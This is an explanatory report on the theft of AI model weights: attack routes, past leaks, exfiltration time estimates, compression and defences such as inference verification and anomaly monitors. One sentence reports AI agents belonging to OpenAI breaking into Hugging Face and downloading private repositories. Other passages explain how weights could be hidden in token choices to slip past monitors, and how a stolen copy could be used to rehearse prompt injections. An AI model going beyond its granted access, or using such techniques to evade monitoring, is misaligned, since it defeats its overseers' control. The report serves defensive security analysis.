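To serve customers, the developer loads the weights onto inference servers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a model like GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, that is 3.6 terabytes, so a single copy would need at least 45 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a busy service runs many copies. Encryption can protect the weights in storage, but an ordinary chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Someone who takes control of an inference server may therefore be able to read them.

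Many of these machines belong to other companies. Developers rent computing power from cloud companies and let them sell access to the developers' models, as Amazon does with Claude. Each partner has its own staff and suppliers, and any of them can make a mistake. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that in October 2026 criminals broke into a cloud provider and used it to reach development machines it hosted for Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses. The break-ins at Fireworks that month also affected some customers of the workplace-software company Notion, who may never have heard of Fireworks.

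Staff computers sometimes hold weights too. A laptop can store a small or heavily compressed model, though it can't run a 3.6-terabyte one. It may also hold a login for wherever the larger models are stored.

### RAND's 38 ways in

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that could bring a thief closer to a model's weights, in nine categories. Its researchers found evidence that attackers had used the vast majority of these methods against real computer systems, whether or not AI was involved.

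| RAND's category | Number of vectors | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | An intruder exploits a known flaw in software that the developer hasn't updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | An engineer types a password into a fake login page |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A bug in the login software lets a stranger in |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Someone finds a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected server |
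| AI-specific attacks | 5 | An attacker tampers with a machine-learning package that the developer installs |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | A spy taps a communications line |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | A burglar walks into the data centre and removes a drive |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | An intruder gets in through a supplier that holds some of the developer's data |
| Human intelligence | 5 | A rival pays an employee to copy the files |

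Two of the AI-specific vectors are extraction and distillation. Most of the 38 are ordinary methods of burglary and espionage.

A thief will usually need several attacks in a row. Suppose an engineer falls for a fake login page. The engineer's account can't open the weights, but it can open an old settings file containing a credential for a backup server that nobody has checked in two years. None of these three mistakes would have been enough alone. RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the thief get closer to the weights, even if many steps remain.

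RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and used their opinions to score how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-funded state operations. Eight of the 38 vectors were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the top two, which suggests that most of the vectors don't require a state. The scores are for an average technology company with only basic security, though, so they probably overstate how easily someone could steal weights from a developer that guards them well.

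The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking. They disagreed more about spies, suppliers and break-ins, which researchers study less and fewer attackers attempt, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant danger. An insider may already have permission to read the weights, in which case many defences against outsiders do nothing.

Physical access can also be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it plugs into. A visitor could leave one on a desk without having to break in.

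### What thieves and leakers have taken so far

The best-known leak of weights involved no break-in. In February 2023 Meta announced its LLaMA language models and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. The leaker was presumably someone Meta had approved, or someone who got the files from such a person. The files held complete weights for models of up to 65 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the largest would be about 130 gigabytes, which fits easily on a home computer's disk. Meta could ask websites to remove copies, but it couldn't get them all back.

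In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it came from Mistral. He said "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2. The leaked weights worked, but they were less precise than the originals, and Meta had already published Llama 2.

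RAND counts one leading model as irreversibly lost, "and arguably two", citing news reports of these two leaks. The arguable case is presumably Miqu. Both developers had voluntarily given the weights to outsiders, so a firewall would not have prevented either leak.

Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, took trade secrets rather than model weights. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for uploading thousands of pages of confidential documents to a personal account over about a year while secretly working with technology companies in China. The documents described the chips, networks and software in Google's AI data centres, and could help a company build the machines to train a model. Documents are far smaller than weights, so the transfers were easier to miss.

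The Fireworks break-ins did reach some weights. In early October 2026 intruders used Fireworks' own internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. On November 9 the company said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report, describes the incomplete models as the unfinished weights of a few customers' models.

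The reports don't identify those customers. Fireworks serves open-weight models, so some of the lost weights may have been customers' adapted versions of models that anyone can download. That would be a real loss to a company that had spent months on the adaptation, but very different from losing the weights of Claude or GPT. 杨 also says the intruders wanted access to AI models that they could resell. If so, they may have come across the weights while looking for keys.

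In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, accessed credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no theft of weights.

### Has anyone stolen the weights of a leading closed model?

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder copied the finished weights of one of its leading closed models. This is weaker evidence than it seems that no such theft has happened.

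The public learned of the LLaMA and Miqu leaks because the leakers put the files online. A spy agency or competitor that stole weights would have good reason to keep its copy secret, and the developer might never find out.

Clever attacks are also the least likely to become public. RAND says most advanced intruders of the kind states employ go undetected for years. Many of the national-security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check these recollections of secret events, but intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered serious breaches despite spending heavily on security.

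The public may not learn of a breach at a leading AI developer for more than a year. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging in early 2023, and the New York Times reported it only in July 2024. OpenAI's executives had assumed that the hacker was a private individual and hadn't told the FBI, according to The Blaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023*, which draws on the Times report. The hacker reportedly read employees' discussions about their technology but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. If the company was right about that, it had no weight theft to disclose.

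Companies can also be wrong at first about what intruders reached. When Fireworks published its first notice on October 9, it had seen no sign that the intruders had reached model data, according to 杨. A month later, after hiring Unit 42 to investigate, it announced that they had reached that data.

Anthropic alleges that several Chinese developers used tens of thousands of false accounts to collect Claude's answers. They would have had less reason to do this if they had the weights of the latest Claude, so the alleged distillation campaigns are modest evidence that those companies, at least, don't have them. But a state could steal a model and keep it for its own intelligence services. A company could also have stolen an older model and want answers from the new one.

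### How the size of the files slows a thief

Sending 3.6 terabytes would take eight hours at one gigabit per second, a speed that many households can now buy. A thief inside a data centre may have much less bandwidth, because an inference server only needs to send out answers, most of which are short.

Brown and colleagues estimate how long the theft would take under such conditions. They assume that the thief already controls an inference server and can read the weights, but can't enter the building and plug in a drive. The developer allows no more outgoing traffic than its customers need, and checks that the traffic looks normal. The thief can therefore get the weights out only by hiding them, a little at a time, in the answers sent to accounts that the thief controls. The time in days is

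T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model, and c is the compressed size as a fraction of the original, so c is 1/16 if the thief shrinks the files 16-fold. E is the amount of data each account receives in a day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the fraction of that data that can carry stolen weights. (The paper describes c as the reduction in size, but the value it uses is 1/32, and the formula only makes sense if c is a fraction.)

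For a 3.6-terabyte model, Brown and colleagues put s at no more than a tenth and N at no more than 200,000, which is 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users. The table uses both maximums, and its last column assumes 16-fold compression. The paper assumes 32-fold compression, which would halve the times in that column.

| What each account receives in a day | Data per account | Time without compression | Time with 16-fold compression |
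|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 0.03 MB | 16 years | About a year |
| The text and one image | 1.5 MB | 118 days | 7 days |
| The text, the image and 30 minutes of speech | 30 MB | 6 days | 9 hours |
| All of that and 30 minutes of video | 1,155 MB | 4 hours | 14 minutes |

The type of answer affects how long the theft takes far more than compression does. Adding one picture a day to the text cuts the time about 50-fold, because a picture contains far more data than ten pages of text. But the images and speech may come from a separate machine, not the server that holds the language model's weights. If the developer restricts the link between the two, the time could be closer to that in the first row.

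The number of accounts assumed in the table also favors the thief. Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba involved almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, an eighth of that number. With 25,000 accounts, every time in the table would be eight times as long, and the compressed theft in the second row would take about two months instead of a week.

### How likely is the thief to escape notice?

A slower theft gives the developer more time to notice it. If the chance of detection is p each day, a theft that takes T days has a (1 − p)^T chance of finishing unnoticed. At 1% a day, a 160-day theft has about a 20% chance of success. If 16-fold compression shortens it to 10 days, the chance rises to about 90%.

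Compression matters less if the developer is bad at detecting intruders. Brown and colleagues use a daily detection chance, p, of 0.1%. At that rate, the uncompressed 160-day theft would succeed 85% of the time and the compressed 10-day theft 99% of the time. The average intruder lasts about 100 days if p is 1%, and almost three years if it is 0.1%. RAND's remark that most advanced intruders last for years makes the lower figure seem more plausible. However, 杨 reports that Fireworks detected the second break-in on the day it happened. Nobody outside the leading developers knows their p, and the developers may not know it either.

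Compression also makes little difference when the theft would otherwise be very quick or very slow. If the theft would take only six days without compression, the thief already has a 94% chance of escaping a detector that has a 1% chance of catching the theft each day. If it would take 16 years, shortening it to one year still leaves the thief only about a 2% chance of escaping. Compression helps most when the theft would otherwise take a few months.

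Assuming a constant p is convenient but unrealistic. The formula gives the same daily risk of detection whether a thief controls two hundred accounts or two hundred thousand, but the larger number should be easier to spot, so a cautious thief would have to choose between speed and stealth. Compressing the weights also takes computing power on the victim's own machines, which someone might notice. Brown and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

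The formula also leaves out what may be the hardest part, which is getting control of the server without setting off an alarm. If a thief has a 10% chance of doing that and a 90% chance of getting the weights out afterwards, the overall chance of success is 9%.

### How far can a thief compress a model?

Companies routinely compress models to run on fewer chips, but they need the compressed version to work immediately and answer quickly. A thief can accept a copy that works poorly at first and repair it later with some extra training. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller the files could be under those looser conditions.

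The researchers compressed and then retrained two open-weight models from Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They tested each resulting model on MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score after retraining |
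|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The main result is in the third row, where the smaller model lost 1.6 percentage points. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The retraining used a billion text tokens, about 0.01% as many as the model's original training. After the same retraining, a model with random weights scored 25.6%, no better than guessing. The repaired model's knowledge must therefore have come almost entirely from the compressed weights, as a thief would want.

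Brown and colleagues say the smaller model's performance on such tasks didn't fall, but this slightly overstates how much ability it kept. When they tested how well it predicted ordinary web text, the average probability it gave to the correct next token was about a third lower than the original model's. Some of that drop may come from the retraining, which used different text. Still, a multiple-choice test can miss damage that would matter in long tasks such as programming, where one wrong step can spoil many later ones.

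The larger model did much worse, losing 5 points at 5-fold compression and 22 points at 11-fold. It was retrained on only 50 million text tokens, a twentieth as many as the smaller model, which may explain much of the difference. At the two milder settings, an existing compression method designed for everyday use did about as well. The evidence that a thief can shrink a model 14-fold with almost no loss in performance therefore comes from one very small model.

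The paper's abstract gives a range of 16-fold to 100-fold "with minimal trade-offs", and the researchers suggest in the text that 160-fold might be possible for Meta's Llama-3-70B. They found that the model's compressed weights matched the originals very closely at 0.1 bits per parameter, but they didn't have the resources to fully test whether the model could still answer questions. They argue that larger models may be easier to compress, and the match was much closer for Llama-3-70B than for the 8-billion-parameter version. This is a reason to run the experiment on a large model, but it doesn't show how well a large model compressed 160-fold would work.

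Any of these ratios could also overstate how much a thief would gain from compression, because they start from 16 bits per parameter, and developers commonly serve models at half or even a quarter of that size. If the files on the server are already a quarter of the original size, a thief who wants a copy one-sixteenth of the original size has to shrink them only another 4-fold, which makes the theft 4 times quicker instead of 16. The thief still has the same amount of data to move, but less of the danger comes from the new compression, because the files were already quicker to steal without it.

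The formula leaves out insiders, but smaller files help them too. A copy of the 3.6-terabyte model at one-sixteenth of its size would be 225 gigabytes, small enough to fit on an inexpensive memory stick.

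## What can be done with a stolen model offline?

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model's abilities without most of its safeguards, which run on the provider's machines as part of the service and aren't in the copied files.

| Safeguard | On the live service | On a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | The provider can turn away a customer it distrusts | The thief needs no account |
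| Rate limits | A customer can send only so many requests a minute | Only the thief's hardware sets the pace |
| Filters | Separate programs block dangerous requests and answers | The thief doesn't run them, and may never have copied them |
| Monitoring | Staff can search the logs for signs of abuse | The provider receives no logs |
| Bans | The provider can shut out an abuser | Nobody can shut out the thief |
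| Updates | The provider can fix a weakness or withdraw the model | The copy stays as it was on the day of the theft |
| Trained refusals | The model declines some harmful requests | These come with the weights |

A stolen model will at first refuse some of the thief's requests, because its refusal behavior is stored in the weights. Further training can weaken that behavior. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes a 2026 evaluation in which researchers got past the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested. Those models were public, but a thief can change a closed model's stolen weights just as freely. Developers also keep research versions without safety training, and a thief who finds one of these has no trained refusals to remove.

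Much of a closed model's resistance to misuse probably comes from the service around it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated tests at Anthropic in which simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. A stolen Claude model would keep only the protection that comes from its training.

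### How much hardware a thief needs

To answer at a useful speed, a model needs its weights in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do its calculations. The memory required is roughly

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

The working memory mostly holds intermediate results for the text in each open conversation, which saves calculating them again for every new text token.

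A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, needs about 1,000 GB for its weights. Eight accelerators with 141 GB each provide 1,128 GB, which leaves 128 GB for conversations. If each conversation took up 4 GB, the machine could handle 32 at once. That would be enough for a small gang but far too few for a business with a million customers. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone would need 15 such accelerators.

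Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters stored at about half a byte each, so the rule predicts 1,400 GB. The files take up 1,560 GB, according to the computing vendor Yotta Labs (2026), probably because some parts of the model are stored less compactly. Eight 192 GB accelerators have 1,536 GB, which is too little to hold even the weights. Eight of the larger accelerators that AMD recommends for running the model have about 2,470 GB, which leaves about 900 GB for working data. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one text token. This reduces the calculation but not the memory needed, because the next token may need different parameters.

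One large server is therefore enough to run a leading model for a few people. If accelerators rented for $3 an hour each, eight would cost about $17,500 a month, which a successful criminal group could afford.

Serving a model to the public takes far more hardware than running it privately. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for commercial use of Kimi K3, according to the hosting company Northflank. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. A thief might have only the weights, without Moonshot's software or the engineers who built the model.

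### What else the thief may lack

Serving software divides a model among the accelerators and schedules its work. Free versions exist for well-known open-weight models, but a closed model may have an unusual design that someone has to work out and write code for. That takes skilled staff, and most people with those skills can earn a good living legally.

The thief may also lack the tools that turn a model into a useful agent. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a study of AI hacking by the consultancy Booz Allen, argues that testing a model in isolation understates the danger, because the risk comes from the model together with its tools, the software that directs it and its freedom to act. By the same reasoning, stolen weights alone are less dangerous than the developer's complete system. A thief can substitute free agent software, though the model may work less well with tools it wasn't trained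 to use.

Later versions of the model are harder for a thief to replace. Anthropic's leading public model went from Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 to Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 by December, so a copy taken in June would have been two versions behind within six months. Developers may also learn from their customers in a way that thieves can't. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from live users.

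### What a criminal group, a rival and a state would gain

Criminals can already use good models through stolen keys, but providers can ban their access and the models often refuse their requests. Running a stolen copy offline would solve both problems, but so would running an open-weight model, which they can get without stealing it.

Open-weight models are also good enough for serious crime. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six releases, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. If a user had loaded a web page containing one of these attacks, the attacker could have read files on the user's computer.

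A stolen copy would let a criminal group carry out somewhat better attacks for as long as the model outperformed free ones, but the group would have to maintain a large server to run it. The group might make more money by selling the weights or by demanding payment from the developer not to publish them.

A rival company has more use for the model itself. OWASP's 2023 entry on model theft gives the example of an attacker who launches a competing language service. Doing that openly would be risky, because the developer might recognise its own model. The rival could more safely keep the copy private and train its own model on the copy's answers. A company that now distils a competitor's model through thousands of false accounts could collect as many answers as it liked from a stolen copy, with the full probabilities and any reasoning the provider normally hides. It could also train the stolen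 model further and skip the most expensive stage of development.

A rival that stole a model's weights would still not know how to build the next model, because the weights result from the developer's methods but don't record them. A company three months behind could catch up once, but to stay level it would have to steal again or be good enough to catch up without stealing.

States have the hardware, staff and patience to make full use of a stolen model. A private copy would let an intelligence agency ask about its targets without an American company seeing the questions, but an open-weight model offers the same privacy. Governments already face attacks that don't require stolen weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

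A state would gain most from an unreleased model. It could use the model secretly for months, whereas a criminal group has to make money and a company has to ship products. It could also look for failures in a model that a hostile government's agencies rely on.

### Is theft a catastrophe if similar models are free?

Nobody can recall a stolen model, monitor how the thief uses it, or keep its safeguards in place. Some people call weight theft catastrophic for these reasons, but they also apply to open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates a permanent risk of misuse for the same reasons. The extra harm from a theft therefore depends largely on how much better the stolen model is than the best open-weight one.

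The best open-weight models are currently a few months behind public closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a public closed model first matched each leading open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

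Suppose someone had stolen Claude Fable 5 when it came out in June. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook it on November 4, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights. For less than five months, the thief would have had a better model than any the public could download.

Scores on public tests may overstate how capable open-weight models are, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests, on purpose or not. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models trailed by four to six months when the questions were public and by eight to ten months when they were private.

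Open-weight models also seem to be further behind in hacking, one of the abilities that people worry about most, than they are overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026 for the research group Epoch AI, puts the hacking gap at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. In May, Epoch AI had put the overall gap at four months. AISI's July estimate for hacking was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

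AISI warned at the time that open-weight models might not repeat the unusually large jump that closed models had made that spring, but one soon did. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi now matches Mythos, a closed model from June, on three simulated networks built for testing attacks. The gap between them was about five months, counting to the publication of Kimi's weights. Neither model could complete the hardest network.

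Some commentators think it is no longer worth debating whether to guard a closed model's hacking skills. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* takes this view of Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos model.

One good reply is that these comparisons leave out the models most worth stealing. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. AISI says that Mythos 5 isn't Anthropic's most capable model. If a developer's best private model were four months ahead of its public one, a thief who took it would be about seven months ahead of the free models, not three. Outsiders don't know how far ahead the private models actually are.

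The other reply is that a few months can matter a great deal. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano and colleagues say that models with similar abilities were publicly available by September. A thief with a copy in April could have searched for the same flaws and reported none of them. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its restrictions worked, and we can't tell from the total how many of the flaws an attacker could have used. But even if only one in a hundred was serious, that would be more than 100 serious flaws.

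The head start is only valuable if defenders use it. If they would have done nothing in those months, a theft just brings the same danger sooner. The Firefox experiment suggests that defenders can be slow even when a fix already exists.

The gap could also widen if open-weight developers permanently withheld their most dangerous models. A stolen one would then have no free equivalent, and its theft would matter much more. Axios reported in August that Z.ai was letting only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, but by October Ament and colleagues described the model as widely available.

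"Catastrophic" looks too strong for the theft of a model already on public sale. The developer suffers a serious commercial loss, and attackers get a few months' advantage. The theft of an unreleased model with a dangerous new ability could be catastrophic, particularly if that ability is outside hacking. AISI cautions that its results can't be extended to other abilities, so they aren't evidence that a free model is close behind in, say, designing biological weapons.

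### Rehearsing an attack in private

An attacker can use a stolen model to practise attacks on the service it came from. Open-weight models are a poor substitute for this because a message that works on Kimi may not work on Claude.

Suppose a thief has stolen the weights of the model behind Larkfield's assistant and wants a delivery note that makes the assistant hand over customers' addresses. On the live service, every failed attempt leaves a record, which is why David C advises watching for failed tool calls. If the thief tests notes on a private copy, neither Larkfield nor the provider can see the failures. The machine described above, which runs 32 conversations at once, could test 11,520 notes an hour if each took ten seconds. The thief could then send Larkfield only the wording that had worked best.

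OWASP's 2023 entry warns that a thief can practise undetected in this way, and can also search the stolen model for sensitive information. If the model has memorised API keys from its training data, the thief can look for them without a rate limit.

An attack that works on the stolen copy may fail on the live assistant, which has hidden instructions that the copy lacks. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker could often obtain those instructions. The provider's filters are harder to reproduce, so the thief may have to test against the real ones and risk being noticed. An update to the live model could also stop an attack from working, even if it worked on the old copy.

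Larkfield can't tell how many times an attacker has rehearsed a note, but an access token limited to the logged-in customer's orders works equally well however much they rehearsed.

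## How can weights be protected, and how well are they protected now?

A developer can protect its weights by restricting access to them, encrypting them and limiting how fast data can leave its network. How much protection it needs depends on who is likely to try to steal them. Strong passwords and prompt software updates will stop most amateurs, but a foreign intelligence service might bribe an engineer or tamper with a chip before the developer buys it.

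### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report sets out five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the attackers it should stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack everyone at random | Multifactor login; regular software updates; a log of who opens sensitive files |
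| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; physical security keys for staff; security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Central storage on dedicated machines; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave; encryption while the model runs; four independent layers |
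| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights that aren't serving customers; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

The number of layers matters a great deal if they are independent. If each layer stops nine intruders out of ten, two layers let through one in 100 and eight let through one in 100 million. But if one administrator's login opens all eight, a thief who steals that login faces only one layer.

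SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Excellent network security also can't make up for weak physical security, since a thief will use whichever route is easier.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND defines SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations by these states, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve this.

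### Fewer copies and fewer people

A developer can't guard copies it doesn't know about, so RAND's levels start with moving the weights to a limited number of monitored systems. Reducing the number of people with access is more controversial. Some of RAND's experts thought the weights could never be secure unless that number fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

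Suppose each person with access has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of stealing the weights or letting someone else take over their account. The chance of at least one incident in a year is then 63% if 1,000 people have access and 3% if 30 do.

Better software can make the choice easier. Most researchers need to run a model, test it or train it further, but few need to read the weight files. A researcher could send a test to a server that holds the weights and get back only the score. This also protects the weights from an outsider who has taken over the researcher's computer.

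In a separate list of controls that matches each measure to threats on OWASP's lists, RAND recommends regular backups of the weights as a defence against model theft. A backup helps a developer recover after someone deletes or damages the weights, but it is also one more copy to steal. It should at least be encrypted, with the key stored somewhere else.

### Encryption while the model runs

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights while the model runs, when ordinary encryption no longer protects them. The hardware decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read.

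Before sending the decryption key to a remote machine, the developer needs to verify that the machine is protected. The machine produces a signed statement of its hardware and the software it is running, a step called attestation. A key server checks the signature and releases the key only if the software is on an approved list.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, though RAND judged in mid-2024 that it wasn't ready for everyday use. Attacks published since then show its limits even in products already on sale.

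In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered the secret keys that Intel's chips use to sign attestations. An attacker with those keys can forge a statement that an unprotected machine is safe. The researchers showed that the attack also undermined the protection on Nvidia's AI chips, which relies partly on the processor's attestation.

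TEE.fail requires physical access to the server, so a remote attacker couldn't use it. But SL4 and SL5 are supposed to stop states, which can recruit a data-centre technician to get that access. StackWarp, an attack on AMD processors that researchers disclosed in January 2026, didn't need physical access. It let someone who controlled the host machine interfere with programs inside the protected area. AMD issued fixes.

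Confidential computing is worth having because, without it, anyone who takes over the host can read the memory. But it doesn't help if the approved software has a flaw that lets an intruder send the weights out.

### Limits on outgoing data

A developer can also cap how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. A server that writes 10,000 text tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs to send out about 3.5 gigabytes a day. If the hardware allows no more than that, a thief who used the whole allowance would take about 290 days to copy out a one-terabyte model.

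The cap has to cover the whole data centre, because a thief who controlled 100 such servers could copy a different hundredth of the model from each and finish in three days.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to accommodate, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The type of service probably explains some of the disagreement, since a text-only service can operate under a much lower cap than one that sends video. Brown and colleagues cite a proposal to compress the model's answers before sending them, which would allow an even lower cap.

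### Checking answers for hidden weights

Even with a cap, a thief could hide the weights inside ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes catching this by recalculating some of the answers on a separate server.

The method depends on how software picks the next text token from the model's scores. One common way is to add a random number to each score and pick the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the same model, text and seed can repeat the calculation and should get the same token.

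Suppose an assistant has written "Your parcel is in the", and the totals for the next word are 8.31 for "depot", 8.30 for "warehouse" and 5.20 for "van". A server that has not been compromised sends "depot", which has the highest total. A thief who controls the server could send "van" to mean 1 and "depot" to mean 0, and an accomplice posing as a customer could collect the weights one bit at a time. If a second server repeated the calculation, the low total for "van" would make that choice almost impossible to explain as normal output.

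It couldn't rule out "warehouse", though. Computers round their results, and the order in which they add numbers can depend on how busy they are. These tiny differences sometimes reverse a near tie on an honest server, so the check has to tolerate them, and a thief can use that tolerance to avoid detection.

In the proposed system, the provider logs every question, answer and seed. An isolated server rechecks a random sample, and security staff review any large discrepancies. Rechecking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the server can score every token of a finished answer in one pass. The sample can also be small. If 1% of messages carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 messages has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

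The researchers then calculated how much a thief could send without failing the check. If the check would accept only one token at a given position in the answer, the thief can't send anything there. If it would accept two, the thief can send one bit by choosing between them. Without a check, the thief could choose any token in the vocabulary and send about 16 bits per token.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, the check reduced the usable capacity to less than 0.5% of the unchecked amount, which slows a thief more than 200-fold. For a one-terabyte model and 1,000 gigabytes of outgoing traffic a day, a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200. (The paper has "Gb", which normally means gigabits, but the sum works only with gigabytes.)

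### How much does the check really slow a thief?

The 200-fold figure assumes that, without the check, a thief could fill every answer with undisguised weights. A thief who already has to hide them in believable sentences is much slower. Brown and colleagues assume that such text can hide about five bits per word, or nearly four per token. The check allows at most about 0.08 bits per token on the Qwen model, so it would slow that thief about 47-fold, though a real thief would find even 0.08 hard to reach.

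If a thief could compress the files 14-fold, as Brown and colleagues did with one very small model, a 200-day transfer would take about two weeks.

Rinberg and colleagues report two false-alarm rates that differ by a factor of 100. The abstract gives less than 10⁻², or one token in 100, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or one in 10,000. In a 500-token answer, the higher rate would wrongly flag about five tokens and the lower one would usually flag none. The paper's charts show the rate in per cent, so the abstract is probably missing a percent sign.

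The guarantee also assumes that the intruder can't alter the logs, control the checking server, predict which answers it will check, or choose the random numbers. These are strong assumptions about someone who has already taken over an inference server, but the checking server is easier to defend because it doesn't have to be fast and needs almost no connection to the outside world.

The researchers tested models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. They present the check as one defence among many. The check does not stop someone from stealing a backup or using an engineer's stolen login.

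### Adding up weak evidence

A patient thief might never send a token that looks very suspicious. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested a monitor that adds up weak evidence over many answers. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the earlier paper.

A monitor that runs forever has endless chances to raise a false alarm. The researchers' solution works like a gambler who bets, at fair odds, that the server is cheating. If the server is honest, the gambler is unlikely to get rich, so a false alarm remains unlikely however long the monitor runs.

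Suppose 10% of an honest server's answers contain a mismatch that isn't a very close tie. The monitor starts with a stake of 1. With the largest bet the method allows, it multiplies the stake by 5.5 after an answer with such a mismatch and by 0.5 after an answer without one. On an honest server the average multiplier is

0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

so the stake doesn't grow on average. If a thief pushes the share of mismatches up to 50%, the stake typically grows by about two-thirds with each answer and passes 200 after about eleven. The real monitor runs seven such bets, with different definitions of a close tie, and raises the alarm when their average reaches 200. If honest traffic stays like the traffic used to set it up, the chance of it ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

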